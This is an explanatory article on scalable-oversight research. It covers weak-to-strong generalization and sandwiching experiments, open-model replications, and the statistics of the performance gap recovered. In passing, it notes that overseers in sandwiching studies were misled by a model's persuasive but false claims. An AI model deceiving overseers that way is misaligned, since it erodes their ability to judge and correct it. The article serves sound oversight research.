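# Small-model replications of weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching experiments

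## The two original experiments

Developers steer language models largely through human judgment. A model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In the best-known fine-tuning method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Steering a model this way works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

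That ability may fail as models improve. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, and fine-tuning on that reviewer's ratings would reward code that merely looks right. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided.

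Such methods are hard to study directly because if nobody can judge the model's work, nobody can grade the experiment either. Researchers instead use an analogous task, one that has known correct answers but on which the supervisor is less capable than the model. They withhold the answers from the supervisor and use them only at the end to grade the results. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI did this by having a small model train a large one. A team at Anthropic, another AI company, had already done it with people, who questioned a model about exam subjects they had not studied and stories they had no time to read.

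### A small model trains a large one

The OpenAI design needs a dataset with known answers and two pretrained models of unequal ability. Burns and colleagues applied it to language tasks as follows.

1. They split the dataset in half, keeping questions that share a passage or premise on the same side. They fine-tuned the small model on the correct labels of one half. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on the other half, mistakes included, became the training labels for the next step.
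2. They fine-tuned the large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of how well the large model can do the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The supervisor's labels on these tasks were soft, meaning probabilities instead of verdicts. A soft label might be "correct with probability 0.7" where a hard label would be "correct", so the student also receives the supervisor's confidence.

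The three test scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

In an invented example, the weak supervisor scores 62% on the test set, the strong ceiling is 87%, and the student, trained only on the supervisor's labels, scores 71%. The student has gained 9 of a possible 25 points, so its PGR is 0.36. PGR would be 0 if the student matched its supervisor and 1 if it reached the ceiling. A student that scored 60%, below its supervisor, would have a PGR of −0.08.

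Burns and colleagues use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where a student outperforms the supervisor whose labels it learned from, which puts PGR above zero. This isn't an obvious result to expect, because training pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's answers, and they concede that with unlimited data, plain training of this kind should end in perfect imitation. They hope to do better through elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has from pretraining. For example, if the large model already has a good internal grasp of whether a scientific statement is true, a few thousand flawed labels may be enough to get it to use that knowledge, and its answers can then be more accurate than the labels. They also found, consistent with this account, that larger students copied the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, though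 they had more capacity to memorize them.

The models all came from the GPT-4 family and covered seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. None had gone through instruction training or RLHF. The smallest are only loosely "GPT-2-level", because the series does not include the public GPT-2 model.

#### Results on three kinds of task

The language tasks were 22 public datasets covering topics such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment. Burns and colleagues converted each into yes-or-no questions with balanced classes, so that guessing scores 50%. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. The effect was strong on these tasks. PGR stayed above 20% even when the student was trained with many orders of magnitude more compute than the supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with both supervisor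 size and student size.

The results differed on chess, where the models had to name the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, with 5,000 for testing. PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors. It passed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Training on labels from very weak supervisors even made some students worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Chess results improved with a chain of intermediate models, in which the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on. This method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the third task.

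The third task, reward modeling, is the closest to how companies train assistants. A reward model predicts which of two replies a human rater would prefer, and RLHF then trains the assistant to score well with it. On OpenAI's ChatGPT preference data, the student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. The design therefore gave its worst result on the task where a good result would have mattered most, and a replication that covers only language tasks tests the design on the task most favorable to it.

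Burns and colleagues concluded from the plain results that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, and they listed this among their main findings. The conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), changes the wording to "may scale poorly" but keeps the same headline figures.

#### The confidence loss

The best-known improvement is an extra training term, the confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict the weak label. In ordinary fine-tuning the loss is the cross-entropy (CE), a standard measure of how far a predicted probability lies from its target. Burns and colleagues mixed two targets:

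loss = (1 − α) · CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α · CE(student's prediction, student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1)

The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. Suppose α is 0.5, the supervisor gives a candidate answer a 0.7 chance of being correct, and the student gives it 0.2. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.7. With the extra term, the student's 0.2 rounds down to 0 and the combined target becomes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. The student's estimate rises a little but stays below 0.5, so training preserves its disagreement with the supervisor.

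The weight starts at zero and climbs over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The rounding threshold shifts so that exactly half of each batch rounds up, instead of staying fixed at one half. This relies on knowing that the classes are balanced. On an unbalanced dataset, the experimenter has to estimate the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions.

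With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Elsewhere the paper gives the plain result for GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor as "about half", so the apparent improvement depends on which baseline one quotes. In its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in ability and said the method still did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it often gave little or no benefit when supervisor and student were close in size. Small-budget experiments tend to fall in that range, so a null result there would not contradict the original.

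### People question a model that knows more

Sandwiching, the older idea, comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, written while Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's starting example was getting health advice from GPT-3. The model had more information about symptoms and remedies than the average Reddit user, but by default it continued a prompt as some random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had succeeded.

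Cotra proposed placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, then finding a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a coding model to solve small puzzles, and people who cannot code then try to bring a model to the same standard. In another, people who speak only one language, perhaps with a dictionary, try to match a translation model trained by bilinguals. The less capable group could break a problem into pieces, or use models that explain technical terms and fetch relevant papers. Cotra also set conditions that many later small experiments do not meet. The base model should have well over a billion parameters, and a project with no humans "probably doesn't count".

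A commenter on the post argued that the proposal is interesting only if training excludes the experts and any data from them, a condition the post had not fully spelled out. Cotra agreed and wished the post had stressed it. The commenter also estimated an 80% chance that the problem has no general solution without major conceptual progress. Cotra thought it was too early to say, given how little anyone had tried.

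The first test came from Anthropic. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes three roles. The non-experts, here called overseers, understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge it needs. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The experts only mark the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design by letting the overseers only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts.

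Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU collects questions from practice exams at school, university and professional level, so most people lack the knowledge to answer many of them. QuALITY asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Any educated adult could answer these questions with enough time, so the researchers allowed only five minutes. This is an easy way to turn a competent person into a non-expert, and it gives a cleaner contrast than MMLU does, as the scores below show.

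For each question set, five paid participants answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and a separate 100 without it. Participants could send the assistant any message and could reset the conversation when they suspected its earlier replies had led it into an error. After entering an answer and a confidence rating, they saw the correct answer.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
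|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both sets, people using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result alone, and 18 and 28 points higher than people alone. The participants' notes suggest how they achieved this. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, and to ask it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question after a reset. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations from the story and checked them against the text.

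Two things weaken the result. On MMLU, a single unaided person did as well as the model with a plain prompt, and four unaided people voting together scored 66.0%, matching the model's best score. It is therefore doubtful that the model was more capable than the overseers on this task, and the gain may come from two parties of similar strength knowing different things. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each group of five for being too good. The one excluded on MMLU scored 84% unaided and, by simple arithmetic, would have raised the unaided average to about 63%. The exclusion fits the design, which needs overseers who know less than the model, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it makes failures of assistance harder to see.

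The participants' overconfidence seems more worrying than any of this. On MMLU, the four assisted participants together reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions and were right on 81% of those. An overseer would have only that confidence to rely on if nobody could check the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they did not face the hardest part of real oversight, deciding without feedback whether a method has become reliable. The feedback does not seem to have taught them much, since accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

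### Better answers from the overseer, or better generalization from the model

Both experiments have a hidden answer key and a supervisor who knows less than the model, but they test different remedies for poor supervision. In the LessWrong post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh writes that scalable oversight tries to strengthen the overseer until the supervision is good again, while weak-to-strong work leaves the supervision poor and tries to make the student generalize well from it. Bowman and colleagues train no models and score the answers a person extracts from an existing one. The OpenAI experiment scores the student after training, and the supervisor never sees the student's answers.

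A weak-to-strong student fails by copying its supervisor's mistakes, while an overseer in a sandwiching experiment fails by believing the model's persuasive but false claims. Bowman and colleagues observed the second kind of failure.

The two designs call for different gaps in ability, as Ansh points out. Weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the gap is wide. A GPT-2-level model can supervise GPT-4 because it only has to produce labels, but it could not hold a useful conversation about an exam question. In sandwiching, the overseer has to be competent enough to ask questions and weigh the replies, which limits how much weaker than the model it can be. A pair of models that suits a small-model replication of one design may therefore be useless for the other.

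Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, argued in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that either approach would solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, and expected developers to combine them. Leike did not like relying on generalization alone because it requires a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can evaluate.

### What a replication has to reproduce

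A minimal replication of the weak-to-strong experiment needs three scores on one test set, for the weak supervisor, the strong student and the strong ceiling. The supervisor must label data it did not train on, and the student must see none of the correct labels. This tests the claim that plain fine-tuning puts the student above its supervisor across most datasets and pairs of models. A fuller replication would also check whether PGR rises with student size on language tasks, falls on chess, and stays low on preference data. The choice of when to stop training also needs care. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped according to agreement with the weak labels on held-out data. Stopping at the point of best accuracy on the correct labels would have added about 10 points of PGR, but they call that cheating because a real overseer has no correct labels.

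A sandwiching replication has to show that the overseer does poorly unaided, that the model alone also falls short of the experts or the answer key, and that the two together do better than either alone. It also needs a baseline in which the model alone is given the best prompting method, not just a plain prompt. On MMLU, using that baseline cuts the apparent gain over the model from 18 points to 10.

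Outsiders could not repeat either original experiment exactly. OpenAI has kept the GPT-4 series weights and the preference data private, and Burns and colleagues give model sizes only as fractions of GPT-4's compute. The paper lists the 22 language datasets, which are public, but its plots replace their names with randomly ordered numbers, so nobody can check the results for individual datasets. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant was also a private company model. Bowman and colleagues hired participants through the data-labelling company Surge AI for at least $20 an hour. Five people answering 200 timed QuALITY questions each would take at most 83 hours in total, costing about $1,700 at that rate, so wages were probably not the main obstacle. Recruiting and training good participants takes work, and with four people per question set, a different four could produce noticeably different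 results.

Outsiders could rebuild the designs with other models. OpenAI invited this by releasing code and setting up a $10 million grants programme for research on aligning superhuman AI. The code re-implements the weak-to-strong setup for yes-or-no tasks and runs on open models, whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune, including GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI warns in the accompanying notes that the code does not use the paper's exact settings, and promises only "qualitatively similar results" when the gaps in model size are large and several random seeds are used. The research group EleutherAI later found the basic effect on 21 language datasets with Qwen and Llama models. In 2026 Anthropic was still using the design, with two Qwen models so small that each fine-tuning run took under two hours.

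## Rebuilding the weak-to-strong experiment with open models

In 2024 the interpretability team at EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with two models that anyone can download. The weak supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the strong student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The study is a good template because it covers all 22 language datasets from the original experiment and the team published its settings and code.

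### Dividing the data

The experiment needs four separate sets of questions. EleutherAI used them like this:

| Split | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training set | Correct | Trains the supervisor |
| Strong training set | Supervisor's predictions | Trains the student |
| Validation set | Supervisor's predictions | Decides when the student stops training |
| Test set | Correct | Scores all the models |

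The two training sets have to be separate because a fine-tuned model does better on questions it has trained on than on new ones. If the supervisor labeled its own training questions, it would partly be repeating correct answers it had memorized. The student would then be training on nearly correct labels, and PGR would rise for reasons unrelated to generalization.

The validation set can't overlap with the strong training set or the test set. On the training set, the student's agreement with the labels tends to keep rising as it memorizes them, which gives no useful signal to stop. If the test set is used to pick the best of many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the choice depends partly on luck, and the test score will overstate how good the chosen checkpoint is.

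Related questions can leak across splits too. A replicator who turns each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, as the original experiment did, has to split the questions before converting them. Otherwise the supervisor trains on one answer option and labels another option of the same question. The code that Burns and colleagues released avoids this problem by making only one item from each question, but it splits the items at random, so two questions about the same passage can still end up in different splits.

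The strong ceiling is trained on correct labels from one of the training sets, but implementations differ in which set they use. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), an open-model study on mathematics problems, uses correct solutions from the second training split, so that student and ceiling differ only in their labels. OpenAI's main script uses the first half, which is also used to train the supervisor. This saves computing time because one training run can produce both the ceiling for one pair of models and the supervisor for another. The halves are random and equal in size, so this shouldn't bias the result, but it adds some noise, which matters if supervisor and ceiling are only a few points apart.

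In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues add a second test set from a different source. Their preference models train on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the extra test questions come from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. This guards against a student that has only learned the quirks of one dataset, and it requires no extra training.

### Training the supervisor, the student and the ceiling

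A language model normally outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. For yes-or-no tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the model's last layer with a small classification head that has two outputs. The supervisor, student and ceiling models each get such a head before they train on their respective labels.

Memory is the main obstacle to doing this with an eight-billion-parameter model. In 16-bit precision, the weights alone take up 16 GB. Adam, the standard training algorithm, also needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight it adjusts, which adds 48 GB at the same precision.

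EleutherAI got around this with low-rank adapters (LoRA). The method freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The number r is the rank, and EleutherAI set it to 8. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The 48 GB of extra storage almost disappears, though the frozen weights still have to fit in memory.

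Using adapters could raise PGR, because a student that can change only in limited ways may learn fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. EleutherAI does not report a comparison with full fine-tuning, so the size of any effect is unknown.

EleutherAI trained every model for three epochs (passes through the training data) with a batch size of 32, so the weights changed once every 32 examples. To save memory, the code processed the examples one at a time and added up their gradients before each change. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change, was 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the supervisor and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama. These are eight to ten times the rates in OpenAI's code for full fine-tuning. Adapters usually need higher rates, so a replicator who adds them to OpenAI's code without raising the learning rate will probably undertrain the student.

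Unless its write-up specifies otherwise, EleutherAI trained with the confidence loss at a weight of 0.5, so its basic result does not come from plain fine-tuning. The team also tried plain cross-entropy when it tested other losses, relabeling and probes, and found no convincing difference between it and the confidence loss.

### Deciding when to stop

EleutherAI decided when to stop training the student by its score on the validation set, which was labeled with the supervisor's predictions. These labels are known to be flawed, but a real overseer would have no better guide.

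The choice matters because a student's accuracy can fall during training. Burns and colleagues tracked students' accuracy on correct labels as they trained. When the student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout. When the gap was large, it often rose at first, then started falling well before the end of the first epoch as the student picked up the supervisor's errors. In EleutherAI's Bayesian interpretation, pretraining gives the student a prior that favors the true answers, but the labels are evidence for the supervisor's own rules of thumb, and enough of that evidence outweighs the prior.

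In the invented example from earlier, the supervisor is at 62% and the ceiling is 87%. The student might peak at 74% (a PGR of 0.48) a third of the way through the first epoch, slip to 71% (0.36) by the time its agreement with the weak labels is highest, and end training at 70% (0.32). A real overseer could find the point of highest agreement. Someone who uses correct labels to decide when to stop training will instead report 0.48 and hide the later decline, which is the failure the experiment is supposed to detect.

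On the original language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping on correct labels gave a PGR 10 points higher than stopping on weak labels and 15 points higher than training to the end. Stopping on weak labels, the legitimate method, therefore recovered only about a third of the available benefit. On the ChatGPT preference data, stopping on correct labels beat training to the end by a smaller margin, about 5 points.

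Using correct labels to decide when to stop training can also distort comparisons between methods. When the gap between the models was large, this added 15 points to plain training but only about 5 to training with the confidence loss, which already reduces the copying of errors. Stopping every run this way would therefore make the confidence loss look less useful than it is.

Correct labels can also leak in through the experimenter's choices. Anyone who tries several learning rates and keeps the one with the best test score has used the correct labels, even if no single run did. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they tuned settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out GPT-4 and most of the other datasets. A small project can do the same by choosing all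 its methods and settings on two or three datasets before using the rest.

The ceiling model, by contrast, may use correct labels both for training and for deciding when to stop. Stopping it at a bad point would lower the ceiling and shrink the gap the student has to recover, which would make the student look better than it is.

### The result on 21 datasets

EleutherAI ran the experiment on 25 datasets: the original 22, a second version of the science-exam set SciQ (one version includes a supporting passage and the other does not), and two additions. EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct item than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, ROC AUC does not depend on the threshold for answering yes, so a student that ranks the items well but assigns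 probabilities that are too high is not penalized. A PGR computed from ROC AUC is not directly comparable with the original figures, which use accuracy.

The supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on four datasets (OpenBookQA and three of the four ETHICS sets). The team dropped these datasets because there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on each of the remaining 21.

The direction of the effect looks reliable. If student and supervisor were equally good and the datasets independent, the student would come out ahead on all 21 about once in two million tries. The size of the effect on any one dataset is less certain, because EleutherAI reports no repeated runs with different random seeds and notes that results varied strongly between datasets.

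The four excluded datasets deserve some suspicion. OpenBookQA consists of science questions that are meant to require reasoning, and a model with half a billion parameters should not get them almost perfectly right. The conversion to yes-or-no items may have left a clue to the label in the text. EleutherAI gives no explanation beyond the perfect scores. A replicator who sees scores like these should read a sample of the items before training anything else on them.

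The study confirms, without access to OpenAI's models or settings, that a student can outperform its supervisor across a wide range of language tasks. It used models from two developers, whereas the original used a single family. Because it tested only one pair, it doesn't show how PGR changes with model size. It also didn't test chess, and the team had no access to OpenAI's private preference data, on which the original got its worst result.

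The compute gap between the two models was also fairly narrow. Llama took about 250 times as much pretraining compute as its supervisor, by EleutherAI's rough rule that compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The widest gaps in the original experiment were many thousands of times larger. Burns and colleagues saw overfitting when the gap was large, so a pair like this one may never show it.

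### The code OpenAI released

Burns and colleagues describe their released code as "not well tested". It differs from EleutherAI's setup in several ways that affect the result:

| Setting | OpenAI's released code (defaults) | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 (four sizes), Qwen 1.8B to 72B | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B |
| Datasets | 5 | 25 |
| Weights trained | All | Rank-8 adapters |
| Epochs | 2 | 3 |
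| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the two smallest GPT-2 models, 10⁻⁵ for the rest | 5 × 10⁻⁴ weak, 8 × 10⁻⁵ strong |
| Student's loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with confidence term |
| Early stopping | None | On weak labels |
| Score | Accuracy | ROC AUC |

By default, the released code takes up to 20,000 training questions, splits them in half, and tests on up to 10,000 more. It sets no validation questions aside and trains to the end. Early stopping on weak labels is the most important addition for getting results comparable with the paper's. The validation questions should come from the training data, because the code already uses the published validation sets of BoolQ and CosmosQA as test sets.

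The five datasets are SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA, Amazon product reviews and Anthropic's public preference data. Only the first three are among the paper's 22. The preference data is an imperfect public substitute for OpenAI's private set because the code doesn't give the model both replies to compare. Each input is a single conversation, and the model predicts whether raters chose or rejected it.

The released code also differs from the paper in the confidence loss. The paper increases the weight on the student's own prediction gradually over the first fifth of training, while the code increases it to 0.05 over the first tenth and then jumps to 0.5. It leaves out the higher weight of 0.75 that the paper uses for the largest students. A null result for the confidence loss from unmodified code is therefore weaker evidence against the paper than it appears.

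The main script takes a list of models, trains each one on correct labels, and then trains every allowed pairing, including each model on its own labels. For each dataset and seed, this takes five runs with two models and 35 with the full list of seven in the plotting notebook. With newer versions of its libraries, the code stops with an error unless the user adds `safe_serialization=False` to the line that saves the model.

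EleutherAI based its code partly on OpenAI's. The code stores the supervisor's predictions and the supervisor and ceiling scores in a shared folder, so testing another training method takes only one new run per dataset. Users have to change the folder by hand when they switch models, or the program may compare the new student with the old supervisor.

The replication that needs the least compute is in a separate part of OpenAI's release and uses images instead of text. The supervisor is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labels photographs from the ImageNet collection. The students are stronger vision models called DINO, which stay frozen while the code trains a single new layer on top of them. Burns and colleagues report that AlexNet gets 56.6% of the images right. A student built on the smaller DINO model reaches 61.9% against a ceiling of 64.5%, and one built on the larger model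 reaches 66.6% against 74.0%, giving PGRs of 0.67 and 0.57. Running this experiment is a good way to check one's understanding of the procedure, but it has no bearing on language models.

### Later users, hardware and time

OpenAI's code has become a common starting point, even though it is unpolished. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps its default settings, with GPT-2 and Qwen 1.8B as supervisors and Qwen 14B as the student. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the code to train Qwen 7B for one epoch instead of two, under 28 supervisors with fewer than a billion parameters each. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* extends the design from yes-or-no questions to written solutions. It fully fine-tunes supervisors of 2 to 7 billion parameters and uses adapters for its student, Llama 2 70B, which makes sense when only the student is too big to train in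 full.

The hardware needed depends mostly on whether one trains all the weights or only adapters. A single graphics card with 48 GB of memory is enough for the smaller GPT-2 models. Burns and colleagues warn in their code that Qwen 7B and 14B will probably need many cards, and that the 72B model takes about 60 GB on each of eight cards even with a memory-saving version of the training algorithm. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* ran all its experiments on one machine with eight A100 data-center cards. With adapters, EleutherAI's pair of models should fit on a single 48 GB card, because Llama's frozen weights take 16 GB and the examples pass through one at a time.

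EleutherAI does not report how long its runs took. The nearest published figure is from Wen and colleagues, whose fine-tuning runs with a 0.5B supervisor and a 4B student each took under two hours. If an 8B model needs twice as long on similar data, one dataset with one seed would take up to about eight hours, four for the student and four for the ceiling. Repeating the baseline on all 25 datasets would take 50 runs of the 8B model, or up to 200 hours, plus much less time for the supervisors. This is a rough estimate, since Wen and colleagues do not say what hardware they used and the datasets differ in length. Using three seeds would triple the total, and a group without enough compute time for that would do better to drop some datasets than to rely on one run of each.

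## Reading the performance gap recovered

PGR combines three accuracies into one number, so it doesn't show how far apart they were. A PGR of 0.4 can mean that the student recovered 10 points of a 25-point gap or 2 points of a 5-point gap. On a test of 1,000 questions, a 10-point gain is almost certainly real, while a 2-point gain may well be luck.

### A gain of five questions

The instructions for OpenAI's released code suggest a trial run with the two smallest GPT-2 models. One published run gave these accuracies:

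| Model | Labels it trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (supervisor) | Correct | 65.0% |
| GPT-2 medium (ceiling) | Correct | 69.9% |
| GPT-2 medium (student) | GPT-2's | 65.5% |
| GPT-2 | Its own | 65.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | Its own | 68.9% |

The PGR is 0.5 / 4.9, or about 0.10, which happens to match the usual result on OpenAI's ChatGPT preference data. It would be easy to report this as a small positive effect.

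The run used the code's default dataset, SciQ. The Allen Institute for AI's *Dataset Card for "sciq"* lists 1,000 test questions, well under the code's limit, so the run used all of them and the student's half-point gain comes to five questions. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions, roughly how far the score would typically move with a different random sample of questions, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

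which is about 1.5 points for each of the three scores. If the supervisor had scored one standard error higher, at 66.5%, the PGR would have been −0.29. One standard error lower, and it would have been 0.31.

If the errors in the three scores are independent, the standard error of PGR is approximately

SE(PGR) ≈ √(SE(student)² + (1 − PGR)² · SE(supervisor)² + PGR² · SE(ceiling)²) / gap

where the gap is the ceiling minus the supervisor. Halving the gap doubles the error. For the GPT-2 run the formula gives 0.41, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.9. Even that is rough, because the approximation breaks down when the gap is itself uncertain, and this gap of 4.9 points has a standard error of about 2.

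The errors aren't independent, since all the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing two models question by question, which usually shrinks the standard error without requiring more questions. On a yes-or-no task, only the questions where student and supervisor disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they agree on 90% of SciQ. The student is then right on about 52 or 53 of the remaining 100 questions and the supervisor is right on the rest, which is about what coin flips would produce. The standard error of the gain falls from 2.1 points to 1.0, still twice the gain.

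Even a test set containing every SciQ question would be too small to detect a half-point gain reliably. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses a standard formula to calculate how many questions a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain at this accuracy, the formula gives about 142,000. Comparing the models question by question would reduce that to about 31,000 if their results agreed on 90% of questions, but SciQ has fewer than 14,000 in total, including the training set.

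The last two rows of the table are a useful control, because no model in them learns from a weaker one. When trained on their own labels, GPT-2 medium lost one point and GPT-2 gained 0.2. The student's half-point gain is smaller than the change that retraining alone produced in GPT-2 medium.

Published error bars on PGR can also be too narrow. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a Qwen-7B student has an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The PGR error is the accuracy error divided by the gap between the supervisor and ceiling scores, about 21 points. This treats both of those scores as exact. With the GPT-2 run's smaller gap, the same 0.9-point error in accuracy would become an error of 0.18 in PGR.

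### Scores above 100%

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with 1,319 test questions. The supervisor answered each training question ten times, and the student was trained only on questions where the supervisor's answers were consistent enough. They then had this student answer the discarded questions, added its most consistent answers to the data, and retrained from the original strong model on the enlarged set.

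Compared with plain training, this raised PGR from 7.19% to 120.50%, while accuracy rose from 75.20% to 81.50%. The two pairs of figures are enough to work out the gap:

gap = (81.50 − 75.20) / (1.2050 − 0.0719) = 5.56 points

The supervisor must have scored about 74.8% and the ceiling about 80.4%. The plainly trained student beat its supervisor by 0.4 points, or five questions, and the final student beat the ceiling by 1.1 points, or 15 questions. The final student's 6.3-point improvement over the plainly trained student is about four standard errors, so it is probably real. Its margin over the ceiling is less than one standard error.

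A score above 100% is possible because the strong ceiling is only the result of a single training run, and poor settings can leave it too low. The student may also have had better training material. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already gone through Meta's own instruction training, and its worked solutions may be easier to learn from than the dataset's. A supervisor can also have knowledge that the student lacks, and a student that combines the two could beat a ceiling trained without the supervisor's help. None of these explanations shows that weak supervision is generally better than correct supervision.

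Shi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek models on 500 problems from the harder MATH dataset, where the implied gap is 8.2 points. An extra round of their method raised PGR from 126.83% to 134.15%. Accuracy rose from 21.8% to 22.4%, or three more correct answers.

### When the supervisor beats the ceiling

If the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling, the denominator of PGR is negative, so better students get lower PGRs. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, had Mistral 7B supervise Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a passage continues. The supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%. A student trained without label filtering scored 86.6%, for a PGR of 9.3. A student trained on filtered labels scored 90.0%, better than both reference models, but its PGR would be −2.0.

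Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in this case and leave the cells blank. The plotting notebook that Burns and colleagues released also drops such pairs. Dropping them is sensible, but it biases the results when the true gap is close to zero. Whether a pair is kept then depends on chance, and the kept pairs tend to be ones whose supervisor happened to score low on the test, which makes the student's gain look bigger than it is.

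*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses a second ratio that avoids this problem. It divides the error of a strong model trained on a small set of correct labels by the error of the weak-to-strong student. A value below 1 means that training the strong model directly on those labels gives a lower error. The GPT-2 run already provides both errors, because its supervisor and ceiling trained on the same correct labels. Using plain error rates instead of the paper's theoretical measure, the ratio is 30.1 / 34.5, or 0.87.

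### Averages over datasets

Averaging PGR over several datasets or pairs of models gives the most weight to those with the narrowest gaps. PGR divides each gain by its own gap, so one point of accuracy, whether from real improvement or noise, moves the average 25 times as much on a 1-point gap as on a 25-point gap.

Guo and Yang use GSM8K to compare plain training with a method that gives more weight to answers the supervisor repeats when the question is reworded. Scores are low because the models had to state the answer before explaining it.

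| Supervisor and student | Gap (points) | PGR, plain | PGR, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B | 1.6 | 0.239 | 0.148 |
| Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 0.012 | 0.181 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 0.192 | 0.293 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | −2.432 | 0.847 |
| *Mean PGR* | | −0.50 | 0.37 |
| *Median PGR* | | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| *Total gain / total gap* | | −0.04 | 0.27 |

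Reweighting improves PGR by 0.86 on average, and 95% of that comes from the last pair. This pair had the largest improvement in accuracy, 3.2 points, but its performance gap is only about 13 test questions. The median improvement in PGR is 0.14.

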